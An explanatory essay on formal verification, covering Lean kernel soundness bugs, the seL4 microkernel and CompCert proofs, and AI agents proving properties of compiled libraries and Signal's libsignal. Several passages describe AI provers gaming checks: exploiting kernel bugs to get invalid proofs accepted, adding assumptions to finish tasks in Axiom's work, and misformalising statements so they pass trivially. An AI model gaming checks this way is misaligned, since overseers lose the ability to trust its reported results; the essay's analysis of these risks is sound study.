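Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, responded to the Collatz affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He avoided gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He objects to how much Lean's kernel has to do. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long and handles little more than applying a function to an argument. HOL Light constructs inductive types, such as the natural numbers, from simpler ingredients outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. Lean and Rocq handle such types, and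 evaluate recursive functions, in the kernel. The Collatz bug was in this code. Paulson suggests, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, that only systems that store proofs as objects seem to need such large kernels.

Commenters there replied that Lean and Rocq need more machinery because their users want to run programs as well as reason about them, and want stored proofs to stay reasonably short. De Moura defends storing proofs because it lets the checker run in its own process, separate from whatever produced them. It also lets other people's kernels recheck the proofs. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* gives this independent checking as one reason for choosing the design, but adds that neither architecture is automatically sound, since one wrong inference rule would make a small kernel unsound too.

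The reply justifies storing proofs but does not show that the kernel has to be this complicated. HOL Light users can also export proofs for other programs to check. The Lean developers seem to agree that their kernel does too much. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels, partly to make the specification behind them easier to examine.

### How much damage the bugs did

Neither de Moura's account of the Collatz bug nor the summer's release notes mention any genuine theorem that had to be withdrawn because of the bugs. Mathlib passes con-leche, so its theorems do not depend on mistakes in the official kernel. Ordinary proofs could not trigger most of the bugs, and Lean's developers fixed the most serious ones within hours or days.

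This is less reassuring when the author is an AI trained with a reward for each proof the kernel accepts. If it can't prove a statement, it may keep trying until it finds a bug, where an honest mathematician would give up, and training then makes it more likely to exploit bugs again. Suppose an AI attempts 1,000 statements, can honestly prove 100 of them, and finds a way around the kernel for 1% of the rest. Then 9 of its 109 accepted proofs are invalid, and some of the statements they were meant to prove may be false.

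In January, in the discussion that Hanson had started, Vlad Tsyrklevich asked why anyone except AI companies should care if somebody games a Lean proof. Brossard answers that governments and manufacturers accept formal proofs as evidence that aircraft software and security products are safe, and that one malicious component could corrupt the proofs of everything built on it. He does not name any product certified with Lean. Nevertheless, by 20 August the public register of security vulnerabilities had an entry for the Collatz bug, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026).

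De Moura said of the bug that "This is going to keep happening", because AIs are so good at exploiting kernels. The defences are also weakest for the largest proofs. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects that large. The Collatz disproof was easy to notice because mathematicians were bound to look closely at a claim to have settled such a famous problem. But a false proof that an obscure program never writes outside its own memory could go unexamined for years.

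## Software verified by people: the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

People can test a proof about a program, unlike one about finite groups, by running the program for years and seeing whether it fails. The longest such test is of seL4, an operating-system kernel. A team in Sydney finished proving it correct in Isabelle/HOL on 29 July 2009, when, according to the seL4 website, they removed the last *sorry* from the proof.

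An operating-system kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode and has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does as little as possible in that mode. It switches between programs, passes messages and controls access to memory, while device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. This keeps seL4 to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

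### Refinement

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, states what each operation must achieve but not how. The executable specification, 13,000 lines, adds data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code, which a tool translates into Isabelle using a formal account of what C programs do.

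The scheduler, which chooses the next thread (strand of a program) to run, shows how the levels differ. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. In the executable specification, it searches queues of threads from highest to lowest priority. The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays.

A lower level refines a higher one if the higher one allows everything the lower one can do. Suppose threads A and B are ready and A has the higher priority. The executable specification picks A. The abstract specification allows A, B or idling, so this choice is consistent with it. A C program that picked a thread that was not ready would violate both specifications.

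To prove refinement for every possible run, the team defined a relation R between abstract and concrete states. Roughly, R(σ, s) means that σ and s describe the same situation, for example that every thread ready in σ is in one of the queues in s. They then proved that if R(σ, s) holds and the lower level can move from s to s′, the higher level can move from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, s′) holds. So if the two levels start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps, and every run of the lower level has a matching run of the higher level.

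One such proof connects the C code to the executable specification, and another connects that specification to the abstract one. Together they show that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. The model lets ordinary programs do anything to the memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It implies that seL4 never crashes, enters an infinite loop or overruns a buffer, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

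The seL4 team proved over 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort on the upper refinement step. Some are simple, such as the rule that every backward link in a list points to the right place. But a stray write from anywhere in the kernel could break that link, so the team had to show that no other operation breaks it.

The most complicated invariants justify shortcuts in the code. For instance, before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching the whole machine would take too long, so the code makes one pointer comparison. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, which are tokens that give access to particular objects, and seL4 keeps a tree that records which capability came from which. The comparison checks whether the block's capability has any children. Two invariants make this check sufficient. Every object in use has a capability,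 and every capability for an object in the block descends from the block's own. So if the block's capability has no children, the block contains no object in use, and seL4 can safely reuse the memory.

Student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The proof found another 144. Most were typing errors, misread specifications or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many of these could have crashed seL4 or created security holes. For example, an interrupt controller returns the number 0xFF when no interrupt is active, and one part of the code tested for zero instead.

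### The cost of the proof

The 2009 proof had 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries and tool-generated proofs. This is 23 lines of proof for each line of C, or 27 if we count only the 7,500 lines of C that the Sydney research group Trustworthy Systems lists as verified. The effort figures below come from *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014).

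| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing seL4 | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from executable to abstract specification | 8 |
| Proof from C code to executable specification | 3 |
| Later proof of integrity | 0.6 |
| Later proof of confidentiality, with changes to seL4 | 3.4 |
| Later verification of the machine code | 2 |

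The correctness proof thus took about nine times as long as the program. The team estimates that a second, similar operating-system kernel would need only 6 person-years of proof, because the tools now exist. They put the whole cost of the first at $362 per line of code. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest level of security certification under an international standard, which requires less proof. (The 2009 paper gave $10,000, which the later paper calls an embarrassing typo.)

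The work a change requires depends less on its length than on how many invariants it affects. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify. The team also once added a kind of capability that seL4 creates on the fly and deletes after one use. This change involved less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions about when it is safe to create and delete capabilities. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

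### Security, machine code and timing

Few people could tell from reading the specification's 4,900 lines of Isabelle that it describes a secure system, so the team proved that it has some simpler properties. One is integrity, which means that a program can't change data without permission. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, proves this and authority confinement, a limit on how permissions can spread. The two proofs took only 7.4 person-months because they concern the abstract specification, and refinement carries the results over to the C code. The team estimates that proving the same properties directly about the C code would have taken ten times as long.

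Confidentiality means that information can't reach a program that has no permission to read it. Defining this requires comparing two runs. Suppose they start in states where everything program A can read is the same, but program B's secrets are different. If everything A can read is still the same in both runs after any number of steps, no information about the secrets has reached A.

Refinement does not automatically preserve this property. Suppose a specification allows a public variable to become either 0 or 1, with no rule for the choice. A program that copies a secret bit into the variable refines the specification but reveals the secret. The team had to remove all such visible free choices from the specification and repair the existing proofs, which took nearly half of the 40.7 person-months spent on confidentiality. They also replaced the scheduler with one that gives each group of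 programs fixed time slots, because a scheduler that responded to what one group was doing could reveal it to another.

These results about the C code would be of little use if the compiler introduced errors. The team therefore checked the compiler's output separately. A tool translated the machine code into logic using a formal model of the ARM processor, and automatic solvers compared each compiled function with its C original. In 2014 this worked for every function in the original proof when the compiler, GCC, used moderate optimisation. With stronger optimisation, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. The team found no compiler bugs this way, but it did find small differences between GCC's interpretation of C and their own. (AI agents have since written proofs about compiled code too.)

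The correctness proof shows that every operation finishes, but not how long it takes, so timing needed another analysis. The team first calculated that seL4 could delay an urgent signal by about one second in the worst case. They then redesigned several parts of the kernel and reduced the guaranteed limit to 481 microseconds on their test board, although in 2014 they had not yet verified some of the redesigned code. A helicopter's flight controller can fail by responding late as well as by responding wrongly, so the original theorem was seriously incomplete for such uses.

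Each proof applies only to particular versions of seL4, and it can take years to extend the proofs to another processor. Proofcraft (2026), a company that some of the original team now run, proved functional correctness for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. In June 2026 it also proved the first functional correctness theorem for the mixed-criticality systems (MCS) version, on RISC-V processors. In such systems, vital software shares a processor with less important software. Proofcraft is now adapting that proof to 64-bit Arm. Also in June, it verified a change that lets a running system switch between several timetables for its groups of programs, whereas developers previously had to fix a single timetable.

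### What the proofs assume

The list of assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is short enough for a reviewer to go through item by item:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, in the Arm version, are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- seL4 manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one for memory addresses.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the machine in a correct initial state.
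- Memory behaves normally while seL4 itself is running. The team proved conditions that should ensure this, but it worked out by hand which conditions were necessary.
- No device misbehaves when it writes to memory directly, bypassing the processor.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak.
- The logic is consistent, and Isabelle and the other tools checked the proofs correctly.

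The developers acknowledge that the assumption about leaks is false. A program may be able to infer another's secrets from how long its own operations take. The theorem rules out leaks through the memory that seL4 uses, but not through timing, because the model does not include time.

The developers report on the seL4 website that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009. They have found defects in versions without a proof, such as the multicore version. Even in verified versions, they have found small defects in each kind of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in their assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. This is the developers' own count, and it excludes any mistakes in the specification. But the same people wrote both the verified and unverified code, so the contrast is what one would expect if the proof works.

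In 2009, the seL4 team had not yet verified the kernel's fast routine for passing messages. When they did, they found a few errors in rare cases. Fixing them meant adding checks that the routine had skipped, which increased the time per message from 224 processor cycles to 259, though later improvements brought it down to 227.

### How proof effort grows with size

seL4 is small, and the cost of verifying larger programs depends on how the effort grows. In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) studied nine projects connected with seL4 and found that person-weeks of work rose in proportion to lines of proof. That gives no reason to expect economies or diseconomies of scale, provided one knows how long the proof will be.

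Proofs seem to grow much faster than the statements they prove. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large projects. They found that the size of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of its statement, measured by the number of different definitions the statement depends on.

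The team had also found that the size of each seL4 operation's specification was proportional to the size of its C code. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) combined the three results. If the specification grows with the code, the proof with the square of the specification, and the effort with the proof, then the effort grows with the square of the code.

The part of the correctness proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. If effort grows with the square of program length, a similar program ten times as long would take 1,100 person-years, and one with a million lines would take about 145,000. For the same reason, the ratio of 23 lines of proof per line of code is a poor guide to other programs. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) criticizes such comparisons, pointing out that a ratio is informative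 only if the two quantities grow in proportion.

The quadratic law has a plausible cause. In a program with many shared data structures, a proof must show that every operation preserves every invariant. If a program twice as long has twice as many operations and twice as many invariants, it has four times as many combinations to check.

But the evidence for the law is weaker than the calculation suggests. Klein and colleagues explain that the correlation is usually much weaker unless they leave out definitions that appear in the statement but not in its proof. They think an engineer could guess most of these definitions in advance, but could only be sure after writing the proof. The constant also varied widely between projects. A later survey of about 200 articles in Isabelle's public archive found a good quadratic fit for only about 50, although software verification was well represented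 among the best fits. The size of a lemma's statement is also a different measure from the size of a program's specification, so the three results can't be combined exactly.

If the law does hold, modular design can still reduce the work. Suppose verifying n lines takes cn² person-years, where c is a constant. Verifying the program as k separate parts of equal size would take k × c(n/k)², or cn²/k. The 87,000-line program would then take 110 person-years in ten parts instead of 1,100, plus the work of specifying and verifying the connections. If the parts stay the same size as the program grows, the total grows only in proportion to the program's length. Verifying parts separately works only if one part can't break another's invariants. Operating-system kernels are hard to divide this way because their parts depend heavily on each other. The programs that run on seL4 are better suited to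 it, since the integrity theorem guarantees that a program without permission to write to another's memory leaves that memory unchanged, and nobody has to prove this again for each pair of programs.

Better programming languages can also reduce the number of invariants that people must prove. Klein and colleagues wrote two file systems in Cogent, a language whose compiler automatically proves that the C code it generates matches the Cogent source. Cogent's type system rules out many memory errors, so they did not need to prove, for example, that objects in memory never overlap. Verifying two operations of one file system took 0.69 person-months per hundred lines, compared with 1.65 for seL4. They claim only that Cogent reduces verification effort by a third to a half, because the remaining operations might require further invariants.

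AI agents that write proofs cheaply reduce the constant c, but the work would still grow quadratically with size if they verified a large, tightly connected program as a single piece.

### An autonomous helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 in its High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Klein and colleagues report that it made successful test flights with seL4 running on its mission computer.

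The engineers did not verify all of the software on that computer. They separated critical parts, such as flight planning, from the parts that communicated with the outside world, and put older and proprietary software in virtual machines running Linux. seL4 enforced the boundaries. The design gave the untrusted software too few permissions to damage the rest of the system, even if an attacker completely controlled that software.

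A Red Team of professional attackers had successfully attacked the original versions of the programme's vehicles. For the new version, the engineers gave the team full administrator access to a Linux virtual machine, as if it had already broken in through the older software. The attackers could not get out of the virtual machine or interfere with the rest of the system. This shows that the separation withstood skilled attackers who started with an advantage, though Klein and colleagues note that it does not prove the helicopter was secure.

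HACMS is the nearest precedent for protecting a machine with an unverified controller, such as a neural network. Engineers could run the network in its own compartment and allow it only to send proposed commands to a small, verified program. In the example of the car approaching a wall, that program would apply the brakes whenever v² reached 2bd, whatever the network proposed. seL4 would prevent the network from altering the program or its data.

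The helicopter differs from an AI-controlled vehicle in two ways. First, the Linux software that the attackers controlled did not need to fly the helicopter, so the engineers could withhold any dangerous permission from it. An AI controller must be able to influence the motors, and seL4 can't check whether a permitted command is sensible. The small program has to check that, so it needs its own specification and a sound model of the vehicle. Second, large neural networks usually run on graphics processors or similar chips that write to memory directly. The seL4 proofs assume that such devices behave correctly, so engineers would have to verify the chip's driver or confine the chip by other means.

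### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria developed and verified in Rocq. Leroy's 2009 article *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes the compiler's main theorem. If CompCert successfully compiles a source program that has no undefined behaviour, then every observable behaviour of the compiled program is one that the source program allows. A program's observable behaviour is its sequence of inputs and outputs, and whether it stops. A program has undefined behaviour if it does something for which the C standard prescribes no result, such as reading beyond the end of an array.

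The theorem allows CompCert to reject a program, so a compiler that rejected everything would also satisfy it. Users need ordinary testing to find out whether CompCert accepts their programs and produces fast code. On Leroy's tests, the code it produced ran about 12% slower than code from GCC with standard optimisation.

CompCert translates a program in 14 steps, and Leroy proved separately that each step preserves behaviour. As with seL4's levels, the results combine into a theorem about the whole compiler. Some steps use certificates. For example, unverified code proposes which values to keep in each of the processor's few registers, and a verified checker makes sure that no two values share a register while the program being compiled still needs both.

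CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 14% of those lines are the compiler's algorithms and 76% are the proof, which is between five and six lines of proof per line of compiler, far fewer than for seL4. The comparison is rough, but it fits the argument about modular design. CompCert's steps run one after another and share little except the program they are translating. Leroy also wrote the compiler in Rocq's functional language, which has no pointers that could overwrite distant data.

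seL4 and CompCert did not fit together perfectly. When the seL4 team first compiled their verified operating-system kernel with the verified compiler, it crashed. Their instructions for the linker, the program that assembles compiled pieces into one file, relied on habits of GCC that the C standard does not guarantee. The team fixed this easily, but another problem was more basic. seL4 deliberately breaks the C standard in places, for example by turning integers into memory addresses. Klein and colleagues believed that CompCert would translate this code as expected, but that its theorem would not apply. That was one reason why they checked GCC's machine code instead.

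In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the best-known independent test of CompCert, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs without undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. Since each program had only one correct output, a disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, including some in GCC and LLVM.

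Csmith found errors in CompCert too, but only outside the part that Leroy had verified. Some were in the front end, which at the time translated C into CompCert's first formal language without a proof. Others came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for a 16-bit number, but the model did not include this limit, so CompCert sometimes generated a larger number, which the assembler rejected. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code, despite about six years of processor time spent trying, according to the study as quoted on the seL4 website. The optimisation errors that Csmith found in every other compiler were absent from CompCert.

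### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in software with more unverified parts. Their 2017 paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

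None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. For example, if a Verdi server crashed while replacing its saved data, it could lose that data. Three bugs were in the specifications. The other two were in verification tools, one of which could report a successful check after the prover had crashed.

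These bugs resemble the defects in seL4's start-up code and in CompCert's early front end. But seL4's developers had much less unverified code to inspect, because the proof of its C code covers the interface through which programs call the kernel, including its handling of badly formed requests. A proof about a distributed system must also model a general-purpose operating system and a network that can lose, delay or repeat messages.

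## Compiled code verified by AI agents: 123 open-source libraries and Signal

The seL4 team proved its theorems about C code and checked the compiled version separately. In the autumn of 2026, three teams used AI to prove theorems directly about compiled programs, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Such proofs don't rely on the correctness of the compiler or of any formal account of what C or Rust programs mean, but they are much longer, because one line of source code often becomes many instructions.

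Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest of the three projects. The company's security researchers worked with Theorem, a formal verification firm, to have Claude prove that programs built from 123 open-source libraries never crash on inputs below a certain size.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to find ones that make it crash. A library can't run on its own because it is a collection of functions for other programs to use, so fuzzing one requires a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to some of the library's functions. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects, already had harnesses for all 123 libraries.

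A fuzz-test harness provides most of a specification because it determines which functions run and in what order. The rest is the requirement that the program shouldn't crash, whatever the input, which everyone agrees on. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 harnesses, that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing past the end of an array) or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition written into the code that stops the program if it is false.

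The theorems cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible fraction of them.

A theorem about a compiled program requires a mathematical description of the machine that runs it. The researchers compiled each harness for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions, and combined it with its library and with musl, a compact version of the standard C library. In the formal model, the machine's state consists of the contents of memory and the registers (the processor's few fast storage slots), along with the address of the next instruction. Each instruction is a rule for getting from one state to the next. For example, `lbu a3, 0(a1)` copies the byte at the address in register a1 into register a3. A model of Linux describes what happens when the program calls the operating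 system, for example to get more memory.

One could follow these rules step by step to find out what happens on a single input. To cover all inputs at once, a proof needs an invariant for each loop. Consider a loop that adds up the n bytes of an input stored at address p. Register a1 holds the address of the next byte to read, and a2 holds p + n, the first address after the input. The invariant is that, at the start of each pass, a1 = p + i for some i smaller than n. The byte at that address is part of the input, so reading it is safe. The loop then adds 1 to a1 and compares it with a2. If they are equal, the loop ends. Otherwise i + 1 is still smaller than n, so the invariant holds for the next pass. The loop must end eventually, because each pass leaves one byte fewer to read. (An empty input needs a check before the loop starts.)

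If this loop ran one pass too many, i could equal n, and the last pass would read a byte outside the input. The invariant would then be false, and no other invariant would make the proof succeed.

Claude wrote its proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had forecast this use of AI ten months earlier, in *Prediction* (2025). Seven bugs in Rocq's kernel had come to light by the following March, so he was too optimistic in calling it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker.

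### Bugs found on the way

If a program crashes on even one input, the theorem that it never crashes is false. Adam Langley (2026), who has written proofs by hand, says in *We have proof automation now* that it is "galling" to discover, after many hours of effort, that a theorem is false. When the theorem is about a program's safety, however, the discovery is useful.

Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML, a text format for structured documents. According to Anthropic's public list of vulnerabilities, libexpat could write past the end of a block of memory when a document combined deeply nested definitions of its own structure with a reference to material in another file.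 The list rates the bug as medium severity. A fuzzer would have had to produce both features in the same input, which may be why nobody had noticed the problem.

A no-crash theorem can hold only for the repaired program, so users of the old version don't benefit until the library's maintainers adopt the fix and the users install it. This can take a while. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported from all of its bug-finding work, most of which did not involve proofs.

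### Why 391 lines of C took 630,000 lines of proof

OpenNET and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) both report that the proofs for the 123 libraries total about 180 million lines. That is more than four times the length of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, although it consists of many separate theorems. The software researcher Alperen Keles puts the project at a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). The 180 million figure works out to an average of about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 harnesses. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

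One of the libraries is cJSON, which reads and writes JSON, a text format for data. Verifying 391 lines of its C code took about 630,000 lines of proof, or 1,600 per line of C. The proof of seL4 took 23 lines of proof per line of C and established a much stronger property.

Most of the difference probably comes from code that isn't in those 391 lines. At 33 lines per instruction, 630,000 lines of proof would cover about 19,000 instructions. Even if every line of cJSON became ten instructions, cJSON would account for fewer than 4,000 of them. The program also contains parts of musl, the C standard library that cJSON uses to allocate memory and convert between text and numbers. A theorem about the whole program has to cover those functions too. seL4 doesn't use a standard library, so its proof didn't have to cover one.

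Working with machine code also makes each step longer. In C, a variable keeps its value until the program changes it, but a proof about machine code may have to show that a function restores a register or that writing to one part of memory doesn't change another. People who write proofs by hand look for ways to avoid repeating such arguments. An AI has less reason to because, as Langley points out, the contents of a proof are in theory irrelevant once its statement is correct.

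Langley gives two exceptions. Sufficiently complicated proofs can use up the checker's memory, and a badly organised proof is hard to repair after the program changes. The second could be a serious problem for compiled code. Adding a line to the C source can move thousands of instructions to new addresses, and any part of the proof that mentions the old addresses then needs updating.

### What the theorems leave out

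A program that never crashes can still give wrong results. cJSON's theorem would hold even if cJSON read the number 12 as 21. Harnesses with assertions give stronger theorems. If a harness asserts that decoding its encoded input returns the original, the theorem guarantees this for every input in the range.

A few programs had fuller specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib compression conforms to the published standard RFC 1950. The project also produced an interpreter for part of Python.

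Each theorem covers only the code its harness reaches, in the order the harness calls it. An application that deletes data and then tries to print it may crash even though the harness never does. The model has only one thread, so it excludes errors that arise when two threads change the same data at once. OpenNET adds that the proofs do not cover malfunctioning hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads its libraries when it starts instead of containing them.

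The theorems are also limited to RISC-V programs, but Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted by the security firm Zellic, that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". A theorem about a RISC-V program does not automatically carry over to a version compiled for a different processor, even from the same source code. For example, the C standard does not define what happens when the sum of two signed integers is too large to store. One compiler may let the sum wrap round to a negative number, which a later check catches. Another may assume that this never happens and remove the check, so the program could crash.

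In mid-September 2026, Zellic and its partner V12 started on the harder problem of x86, the design used in most servers and many personal computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about one complete program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The program uses glibc, the standard library on most Linux systems. Before reaching its own code, a simple C program typically executes about ten times as many different instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V. Glibc also has several versions of common functions and uses the one that suits the processor. On the processor Zellic used, its function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in musl's RISC-V version.

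The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may still crash while glibc starts up, but the theorem limits what the program can do before the crash, including what it can print. The proof assumes one particular model of processor and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. Zellic calls its release a research preview, and the program has only one thread and no dynamic linking. The release shows that verifying x86 code with glibc is feasible, but nobody has yet done for x86 what Anthropic and Theorem did for 239 RISC-V harnesses.

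### What DeepMind proved about Signal

An encrypted messaging app that never crashes could still send every message unencrypted. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that the Signal app uses to encrypt messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI agents that wrote the proofs and the security properties that the proofs established.

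A conversation on Signal begins with a handshake called PQXDH, which gives two phones a shared secret key. Its older part is based on the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Alice picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, where g is a public value in a suitable number system. Bob picks b and sends gᵇ. Each can then calculate gᵃᵇ, which equals both (gᵇ)ᵃ and (gᵃ)ᵇ. An eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ has no publicly known way to calculate gᵃᵇ in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it, so PQXDH adds a second secret, exchanged by a method meant to resist quantum computers, and derives the key from both.

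After the handshake, a procedure called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the key. In simplified form, each key comes from the previous one through a function H that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, so k₁ = H(k₀) and k₂ = H(k₁). The phones delete old keys, so someone who steals k₂ cannot recover k₁ or read the messages it protected. This property is called forward secrecy. The thief can still calculate k₃ and the keys after it, so the phones regularly exchange new secrets and mix them into the key. A thief who doesn't know those secrets cannot calculate the new key, and the conversation becomes private again. This is called post-compromise security.

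DeepMind's agents proved both properties, as well as the secrecy of the handshake and authentication, which means that an attacker can't pass off a message as coming from someone else. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Earlier proofs about a protocol's design could not rule out a mistake in the program that implements it.

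The proofs are of two kinds, which make different assumptions about the attacker. In a computational proof, the attacker may use any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. The proof shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also break one of its basic components, such as the function H. Since nobody has proved that those components are secure, the theorem has to assume it. A symbolic proof assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the right key. The attacker can intercept, replay and recombine messages, but can't exploit any weakness in the encryption itself.

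EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes computational proofs of message confidentiality and authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, which hold only against attackers with ordinary computers. It also describes a symbolic proof of the handshake's secrecy against a future attacker with a quantum computer. The quantum guarantee is therefore narrower, and it relies on a more idealised model of cryptography.

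### Scope and size of the Signal proof

As in Anthropic's project, the theorems are about a harness, in this case a small command-line program that includes libsignal, sets up two-person conversations and exchanges messages. DeepMind compiled it for AArch64, the processor design used in nearly all current phones, so it is closer to what people use than a RISC-V program would be. But it isn't the Signal app, and the proofs don't cover group chats.

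They also exclude key generation. If a phone picked its secret numbers in a predictable way, an attacker could guess them and calculate every later key. The theorems would still be true, because they only cover keys that the attacker can't guess.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, though DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), reports only "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and the model of AArch64 instructions. That is about one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but more than five times as many lines as seL4's abstract specification.

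DeepMind had one agent draft the specifications under human guidance, and a team of other agents then worked on the proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. This prevents agents from finishing their tasks by adding assumptions, as they did early in Axiom's work on the finite simple groups.

To test the specifications, the researchers put two old bugs back into the program. Lean checked proofs that each buggy version violates one of the symbolic security theorems. If the specifications had been too weak to rule out these bugs, the original theorems would have given much less assurance. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known. The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine more closely.

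### The work that people still did

DeepMind says the verification took four weeks. Nine people wrote the technical report. If they all worked on the project full-time, it took 36 person-weeks, or about eight person-months. The proof of seL4 took 11 person-years, not counting general tools. The projects are too different for an exact comparison, and the four weeks may not include building the agents. Still, a small team can now produce a proof of millions of lines in weeks, and the proofs for the 123 libraries would have been impractical to write by hand.

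People still decided what to prove. The developers who wrote the OSS-Fuzz harnesses had chosen which functions to test years before anyone thought of using the harnesses for proofs, and DeepMind's researchers approved the definition of each security property. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), by two engineers at the verification company Runtime Verification, argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Before a prover can start on a concurrent queue, for instance, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that the queue never corrupts memory, that it returns items in the order they arrived, or that no thread ever blocks another.

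Some evidence suggests that AI is still unreliable at this part of the job. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to write a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned essentially the one in the appendix of a well-known paper, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The leading AI models in that test wrote formal descriptions that were almost always grammatical but matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

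The three projects on compiled code largely avoid this difficulty because nobody has to describe each program by hand. The proof is about the program's own instructions, and the same model of the processor works for every program. Engineers can also test that model by running the same instructions on it and on real chips. A mistake in the model would affect every theorem that uses it, but checking it carefully is also far more useful than checking a description of a single program.

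No such shortcut exists for the property itself. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met, and Lean accepts a proof of the statement. They also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to make such mistakes.

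Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries because "does not crash" means much the same for all of them. Proving that each library does its job correctly would require a separate specification for each, and people would have to read all of those specifications.

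## Programs that AI wrote together with their proofs

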